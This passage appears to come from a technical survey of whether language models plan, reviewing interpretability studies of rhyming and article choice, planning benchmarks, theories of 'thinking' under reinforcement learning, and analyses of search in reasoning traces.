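Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Part of the difference may come from their method, which also kept later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier words for attention. Wu and colleagues allowed that adjustment. In the larger model Gemma-2-2B, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn examined which features (simpler components of the activations) help predict tokens up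 to five places ahead. Features that mainly affect later predictions tended to contribute less than features that mainly affect the next one, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. However, this is an average over ordinary text, so it would barely reflect planning that happens only in the occasional poem or program.

Pre-caching isn't planning either. The small transformer stored its sines without choosing between possible futures.

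### Rabbit or habit

A rhyming couplet is a better test, because the second line has to end in a rhyme and the words before it should lead up to that rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's calculations using 30 million simpler features. They gave the model a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

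The model normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more likely, so the planned ending affected the middle of the line. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the "green" features produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

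This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists in one model, but weaker evidence about how often the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder lacked the right features. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One part of the evidence for planning in Haiku has since become less convincing. Injecting "green" into the carrot couplet worked only at the line break, which seemed to be where the model plans but is also the last token before it starts writing. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the test with seven combinations of open models and transcoders. In all 247 cases with a detectable effect, the effective position was again the last token of the prompt, but the injected word opened the line in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines that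 contained it, and the rhyme never changed. Steering that only affects the next word can therefore produce the same dependence on position. The objection doesn't apply to Haiku's rewritten lines, in which the injected word came at the end of a sensible sentence. The size of the effect also varied by six orders of magnitude between transcoders, so a failure to find planning with one of them could be due to the transcoder rather than the model.

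### Why "an" comes before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning as planning that takes place in a model's activations rather than in its written text, and they set two conditions for it. First, the model must represent a later word or concept, and this representation must cause the model to write that word (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

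The second condition excludes many cases of mere anticipation. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

The paper's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The test included 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always preferred "a". Performance improved at 4 and 8 billion weights, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

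In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description activates features for "accountant", which activate features for writing "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less probable. Amplifying them fivefold in cases the models had got wrong made "an" much more probable. Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

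Two simpler explanations are possible. The "accountant" features might resemble the word "an" closely enough to promote it directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for a second task, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 2". Small models calculated the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their failure was in planning.

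Qwen-3 models seldom plan much further ahead than this. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better. With the replacement features still in place, the model was as likely to end on the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

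When writing rhyming couplets, the models mostly start the second line without a plan for its ending. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word becomes active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before the model writes "in the night". Larger models have more such cases.

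Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output does have to, so it may learn to plan more, though they didn't test this.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui also compared their probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line, to check whether the line break is a special place for information about the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, only the largest model showed a clear advantage.

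In the patching experiments, only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Patching had an effect at the last word of the first line up to about layer 30 of 62, and at the line break after that. The effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the effect ranged from 40% to 90% between them, but it stayed close to zero in every other model.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. To isolate their effect, Ma and Rui changed only the activations at the last word, recorded these heads' outputs, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This switched 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the peak effect. Random sets of heads had no effect.

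Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in both Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui found no sign of the change of position in Gemma-3-12B, so size alone doesn't explain it.

The information may also be much less than a plan. A line that must end in "-ight" could still end in "night", "light" or "bright", and these experiments changed the rhyming sound without showing that the model had selected a particular word.

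### Different tests, different answers

Maar and colleagues' claim that implicit planning is universal rests partly on the finding that steering activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested. A model could pass this test without planning, by attending to that word only when generating the rhyme, because changing the word's activations is much like changing the word itself.

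The better evidence comes from a test in which models saw only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and filled in the gap. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards that rhyme. For example, Gemma-2-9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed in a golden" makes "light" easy to guess.

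This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but they were still steering their models towards the new rhyme, and the models could still see the first line. Either the steering or the first line could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues traced rhyming in Gemma-2-9B mainly to two attention heads, which usually affect the output only towards the end of the line. Both sets of results fit a model that prepares the last few words without planning the whole line.

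Nainani and colleagues set a stricter test. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later word and suppressing it removes that word, changes the next token and changes something in between. When Gemma-2-2B finished the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", no feature passed. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before that word.

The same model sometimes passed the test when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is element 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" at the end of the rule. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket and left the rule out. The test is easier to pass in code than it seems, because anything that disturbs the comma also removes the rule and its "1". The case for planning therefore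 depends on whether the feature really represents that "1".

Probing studies suggest that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models generate random samples, and its predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead. They improved as the models' own output accumulated, up to an R² of nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. The paper interprets this improvement as stronger planning, but a model also becomes easier to predict when it settles into a regular pattern, such as counting by twos.

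### A goal or a guess about the writer

Writing can be modeled as a simple MDP in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the result is certain. "Accountant" needs "an" before it much as a STRIPS operator needs its precondition, and working back from the noun to the article resembles means-ends analysis. STRIPS can chain many such steps, but most of the evidence from language models concerns one step or a short phrase.

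The same behaviour also follows from accurate prediction. Suppose that, given the description, a writer has "accountant" in mind with probability 0.7 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3. A good predictor must compute

P(an) = Σ P(an | w) P(w) = 0.7,

where the sum runs over the possible nouns w. It has to represent "accountant" before the article, and that representation will affect both words, so it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Yet the model has only a belief about someone else's hidden intention, like the beliefs that sequence models hold about hidden states. It commits itself when it writes "an", which rules out "bookkeeper".

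The theory of planning as inference fits the writing of couplets even better. Most couplets in the training text rhyme, so predicting the second line means inferring which words are likely given that the line will end in a rhyme. Attias's planner similarly assumed that it would succeed and inferred which actions were likely given that success. The theory gives the right probabilities for each word, but it doesn't distinguish a model that picks "rabbit" at the line break from one that finds a rhyme at the last moment, if both produce the same lines equally often.

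Some evidence suggests that models represent alternatives. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. Models kept information about correct continuations that they did not use, and looked further ahead in tasks that required it. The measure averages over many texts, and it can't show whether a model compares the alternatives or merely assigns substantial probability to several of them.

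Bush and colleagues also required an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, which is not part of either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The Sokoban network did this by weakening paths that ran into walls. None of these studies found the equivalent in a language model, which would be a "rabbit" feature that weakens because no sensible line leads to that word.

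## Planning in written reasoning, from 2024

A language model can also plan in the text it writes before its answer, for example by naming an option, working out what would follow and rejecting it. Models used to do this mainly when prompted to. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long reasoning traces. DeepSeek followed with R1 and published R1's training method.

### Rewarding only the answer

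Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe this training in *Position*. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a planning puzzle, and writes a trace followed by an answer. The program checks only the answer. Training then makes everything the model wrote in successful attempts more likely, and everything it wrote in failed attempts less likely.

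Reinforcing correct attempts can lengthen reasoning traces even when length is not a training goal. Suppose a model writes a long trace in 5% of its attempts and is right 40% of the time when it does, compared with 10% when it writes a short one. Long traces then make up 17% of its correct attempts. If each round of training taught the model to reproduce only its correct attempts, the share of long traces would rise to 17%, then 46%, then 77%. The model must already write some useful long traces at the start for training to reinforce them.

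A trace with a mistake earns the full reward if the answer is right. An early version of R1, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek used extra data and filtering to make the final model's traces more readable.

### Can language models plan?

Kambhampati and several of the same colleagues had argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can't plan by themselves. They thought other researchers had mistaken general knowledge about planning tasks for the ability to produce a working plan. For example, a model may give extensive, accurate information about travel and still produce a plan in which the traveler boards the plane before buying the ticket. They proposed letting the model suggest plans and having a separate program check them.

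Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested o1 in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) and found that it planned much better than earlier models, but it required a great deal of computation and its plans were not guaranteed to be correct. Adding a program to check the plans provided that guarantee and improved the results further.

The strongest reply is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, described them with facts and operators much like those of STRIPS, and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu. To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also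 replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and serving sandwiches | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
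| All eight domains | 245 | 231 | 234 |

Gemini sometimes identified a puzzle from its structure alone and may have memorized similar ones. But in the four domains that it never identified, random names reduced its total of solved tasks by only seven. GPT-5 depended more on the names, and random ones reduced the number of tasks it solved from 205 to 152.

These results refute the claim that language models can't solve planning problems by themselves. The comparison favours the models on computing power, because each conventional planner had one processor core and 30 minutes per task, while the models ran on large clusters. Any valid plan counted as a solution, but conventional planners are still far ahead when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

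Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied plan length in Blocksworld. They kept the target blocks in separate towers, so the shortest plan takes two actions for every block lying on top of a target, plus two for every target after the first. If seven blocks cover one target and three cover another, the shortest plan has 22 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 targets, while a conventional planner reached its 60-second limit at around 25. When it succeeded, the model used about 47 tokens of reasoning per action, whatever the size of the problem.

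Bohnet and colleagues interpret this steady rate as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step. But these problems need no search, because they can be solved by clearing each target in turn and stacking it. The model might equally be following that procedure, which they acknowledge they can't rule out. When two targets shared a tower, the procedure no longer gave the shortest plan, and the model's valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The paper is also inconsistent about the easier problems. It describes successful plans as always optimal, but reports that the model solved about 58% of one series and only 21% optimally.

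Other benchmarks are less favourable. On the topological puzzles of *MindTopo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 49.8% on the planning tasks and 59.5% on the reasoning tasks, and every model did worse at planning than at reasoning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents built on four models failed most problems with plans of only 2 to 30 actions, usually by attempting actions whose preconditions didn't hold. They rarely identified impossible problems, and when they could inspect the state before acting, they tended not to. The most expensive prompting methods raised costs by 20 to 30 times without improving average success. Results depended mainly on the underlying model, which may explain much of the contrast with Gemini.

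GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, so length alone doesn't seem to be the difficulty. Recovering from a bad step may be harder. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model must follow links from one Wikipedia page to another. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since succeeded by stronger models, solved fewer than 30% of the hard cases. They chose sensible routes at first, but after a failure they often got stuck in loops. Korf's real-time search avoids such loops by raising its estimate of the distance to the goal from each state it leaves. A model that relies on rereading its own history may not make that update.

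Some of the disagreement may arise because "planning" covers more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions of eight types. A statistical model with two abilities fitted the results best:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ converts each difference to a probability. One ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other covers the problem as a whole, such as which facts can ever become true and which ones every plan must pass through, like the doorway between two rooms. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, neither ability can make up for the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer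 is 0.18, and perfecting the first would raise it only to 0.2. Larger models and longer traces improved the ability to handle single steps but had little effect on the other. Huang and colleagues tested no model near the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap may be smaller there.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that reasoning traces improve answers, but now object that people read too much into the traces. An "aha" in R1's output does not necessarily reflect an insight, and a trace that looks like planning may not be what leads to the answer. Good scores can't resolve either question, because training rewards good answers but places no requirement on the trace.

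### Thoughts as actions

It is puzzling that reward should teach a model to think at all. Writing a thought earns nothing and changes nothing outside the model. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study this with a thought MDP, which adds three parts to an ordinary MDP:

- a set of thought states, τ;
- a set of thought actions, c;
- a rule for which thought state follows each thought action.

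At each step, the agent either acts or thinks. Acting changes the world state s and may produce a reward, but doesn't change the thought state τ. Thinking changes only τ and produces no reward. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and the actions are the tokens of the answer. The agent's policy depends on both s and τ, so each thought state selects a sub-policy, a different way of acting in the world.

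Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent can always reach some positive reward, and that each thought has only one possible result. The world doesn't change while the agent thinks, but the discount γ applies to thoughts as well as actions.

They prove that an optimal policy never produces thoughts. Suppose one produced k thoughts in state s before acting from thought state τ′. Its value would be γᵏV(s, τ′), because the thoughts only delay the reward. The agent could instead act from the start as it would have in τ′ and get the full V(s, τ′), so the policy was not optimal.

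Thinking can still be useful while the agent is learning. Policy iteration compares the options under the current policy, and a thought that leads to τ′ is worth γV(s, τ′). If this beats every action, it also beats the action the agent would have taken, so

V(s, τ) < γV(s, τ′) < V(s, τ′).

Policy iteration therefore picks a thought only if the agent already has a better sub-policy that the thought would activate. When γ is 0.9, that sub-policy must be worth at least 11% more to make up for the delay. The agent stops thinking when another thought would no longer bring enough improvement, a trade-off much like the value of computation.

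Suppose the corridor agent has two sub-policies, "always go left" in thought state 0 and "always go right" in thought state 1. It starts in state 0 and can switch to state 1 by thinking. After one round of policy iteration, it goes right from cell 4, and in cells 1 to 3 it thinks first and then goes right, so it reaches the reward from every cell. Without the option to think, one round would have corrected only cell 4. Later rounds replace the thoughts with direct moves, one cell at a time, until the agent no longer thinks.

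This explains why pretraining matters. A model trained on a large amount of text can already produce many continuations, some of which solve the problem, and a thought can make a better one more likely. A model with random weights has no better sub-policy for a thought to activate.

To check that thoughts can have this effect, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, with or without the intermediate totals in the prompt. The totals raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 5% to 96% and improved every other model's accuracy too. The researchers had written the correct totals themselves, leaving only the last addition to the models, so the test confirms that a good thought helps but doesn't show that the models would produce one.

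In their second experiment, an agent learned which thoughts to output. They first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that output "A" or "B" and then walked to the matching corner of a 5-by-5 grid, with the two corners opposite each other. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the transformer for visiting both corners in order. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. An agent without pretraining learned nothing. A pretrained agent that couldn't output the letters still learned, but slowly, by discovering that a few moves in one direction also triggered its habit of continuing to that corner.

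The theory leaves out prediction and search, as Hanna and Corrado point out. In a thought MDP, a careful forecast and a meaningless symbol work equally well if they trigger the same sub-policy. The theory doesn't require the agent to form several plans or compare their consequences. The proof about optimal policies also assumes that the agent can store the best action for every state. A language model has far too few weights to store the solution to every problem, so it may always benefit from thinking. Hanna and Corrado leave agents with limited capacity to future work.

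### Learning when to plan

Agents that act over many steps also have to decide how often to stop and plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the benefit of a new plan as

A = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)],

where c is everything the agent has seen so far, p_old is its present plan and V is the reward it can expect if it follows a plan. Planning is worthwhile when A is greater than the cost

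C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The costs of planning come from writing the plan, the time it takes, and the erratic behaviour caused by changing plans too often. The last cost is modelled as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans, so frequent planning does the most harm when the plans are poor.

They first told a Llama model with 70 billion weights to plan at fixed intervals in a maze-like graph and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The model did best in both when it planned every few steps. When it planned at every step in the graph, it doubled back more than at any other setting. Model predictive control also replans at every step, but it solves the same well-defined problem each time, whereas a language model may produce a quite different plan. Prompts to plan "only when necessary" didn't work,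 because the models usually planned at every step or not at all.

The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, to make the decision. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned at varying intervals, and then learned by reinforcement learning with a small penalty for each token of planning. It never calculates A or C, but planning too often reduces its reward.

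The trained agent learned faster than one that had imitated the same moves without the plans. It slightly outscored the 70-billion-weight model, 0.387 to 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. It also followed plans written by people, and with that help it collected diamonds, the game's final goal, which no agent managed alone.

Without the imitation stage, agents that were allowed to plan did worse than agents that weren't. This fits Hanna and Corrado's theorem, since the agents had no useful planning habit that the reward could strengthen. Raising the penalty made trained agents plan less with little loss of reward, so they could evidently do part of the work without writing it down. The thought MDP predicts the same shift from thinking to direct action.

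### Search trees from reasoning traces

Neither theory shows whether a trace contains a search, or whether that search determines the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied both questions using four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good moves.

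Twenty-seven entrants played a tournament of 1,404 games. Complete reasoning traces were available for 14 of them, including one model entered at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 9,696 traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree whose first level contains the moves the model considered, the second the opponent's replies, and so on. In a check against 140 trees made by hand, 75% of GPT-5's trees matched exactly, and most of the others differed only slightly.

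Models with larger trees won more games. The model entered at two effort levels, with the same weights, built larger trees and won more at the higher level. But the trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves across models, counting each player's turn as a move, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research on people playing the same game had inferred depths of 4 to 6, with better players searching deeper. Among the models, considering more first moves predicted winning (p = 0.0025), but depth did not significantly predict it once breadth was taken into account (p = 0.82). With only 14 entrants, the regression could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

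To find out how the trees affected decisions, Chen and colleagues compared rules for choosing a move. Each rule used a function h(s) that scores a position by its patterns, such as three pieces in a row, with weights fitted to the model's moves. A position at the edge of the tree has the value h(s), and any other position has the value

V(s) = (1 − w)h(s) + w × (best V(s′) on the model's turn, worst on the opponent's),

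where s′ ranges over the next positions in the tree. With w = 1, the rule is an ordinary game-tree search that relies entirely on the deepest positions. With w = 0, it looks only at the position after the first move. Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 3 but allows a reply that lowers the score to −5, while move B scores 2 and the best reply lowers it to 1. The search rule prefers B and the short-sighted rule prefers A.

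The short-sighted rule predicted moves better for all 13 entrants with enough data. Where the two rules disagreed, the short-sighted rule alone was right on 1,236 turns and the search rule alone on 512. When the researchers fitted w to the data, it was close to zero for every entrant. For people, the search rule had been the better predictor. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more, perhaps because noticing a threat on the board partly substitutes for simulating the opponent's reply.

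This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the search rule. A trace doesn't list every reply, and a model may write out the dangerous replies to one move while leaving another move unexamined. The search rule would then give a lower score to the move the model had checked most carefully.

The pruning experiment avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models, had each model choose again from the edited trace, and counted how often the move changed:

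| What they removed | Moves changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but keeping paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but also keeping deeper analysis | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

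The traces therefore affect the choice, contrary to the most sceptical reading, but the deeper analysis adds almost nothing. One weakness is that a paragraph about the first move might include a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Keeping that paragraph would then keep the benefit of the deeper analysis.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons models might ignore their own look-ahead. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, or the models may have learned to give little weight to distant predictions, which are often wrong. Unlike people, they also face little pressure to stop writing analysis that doesn't help.

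The study covers only one game. It excludes most proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because they provide only summaries of their reasoning, and stronger models may search more deeply. The comparison with people is indirect, because people's search depth comes from a model fitted to their moves, while the language models' depth comes from what they wrote. A language model could look further ahead in its activations than in its written reasoning, as the chess networks seem to.

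### Search run by a program

In tree-of-thought methods, a programmer writes the search and uses the model as a component, rather than relying on the model to search within its trace. In the Game of 24, for example, the task is to make 24 from four numbers, such as 1, 3, 5 and 8. The model generates possible first steps, including 5 − 3 = 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 8. A program stores these steps, uses the model to rate how promising each one is, and selects which to continue. One continuation is 2 + 1 = 3, followed by 3 × 8 = 24.

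Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, translates these methods into the terms of heuristic search:

| Heuristic search | Tree-of-thought program |
|---|---|
| State | The problem and all the thoughts so far |
| Successors | A few next thoughts suggested by the model, which may differ each time |
| Cost so far, g | The number of thoughts, their improbability, or nothing |
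| Heuristic, h | Usually the model's rating of how promising the state is |
| Goal test | A program's check or the model's judgement |

A*'s guarantee of finding a lowest-cost solution requires an h that never overestimates the remaining cost, but a model's rating is usually a guess at the chance of success, not a cost. A program can convert a probability p into −log p, but the estimate can still be wrong. None of the methods that Sharon surveyed calculates h from a description of the problem, so none has A*'s guarantee. Two other methods run A* with estimated values of h and also lack the guarantee. The program can also miss a solution because the model never generates the right step, or because the model rates that step poorly and the program permanently discards it.

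Whether such a search helps depends on how well the model can judge its own work. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests plans made of software tool calls, compares several methods on 14 models. Gemini's best method was tree of thoughts, at 73.4%, and GPT-5.4's was RAP, another search method, at 65.7%. With RAP, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 28.3% and a Ministral model with 3 billion scored 3.9%. Small models generally did better when they alternated between reasoning and acting, without a search.

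Huang and colleagues told models to conduct a search themselves, keeping files of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends, as a textbook search would. This differs from running the search in code because the model still had to decide what to write in the files and how to use it. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with an ordinary reasoning trace.

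In a tree-of-thought program, the code determines how the value of a distant state affects the next step. If the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a bad result deep in the tree lowers the score of the move that led there, whether or not that result would have affected the model's own choice. The program can still choose badly if the model's ratings are wrong, but it can't write out a long line of play and then choose a move without using it, as the models in four-in-a-row seem to have done.
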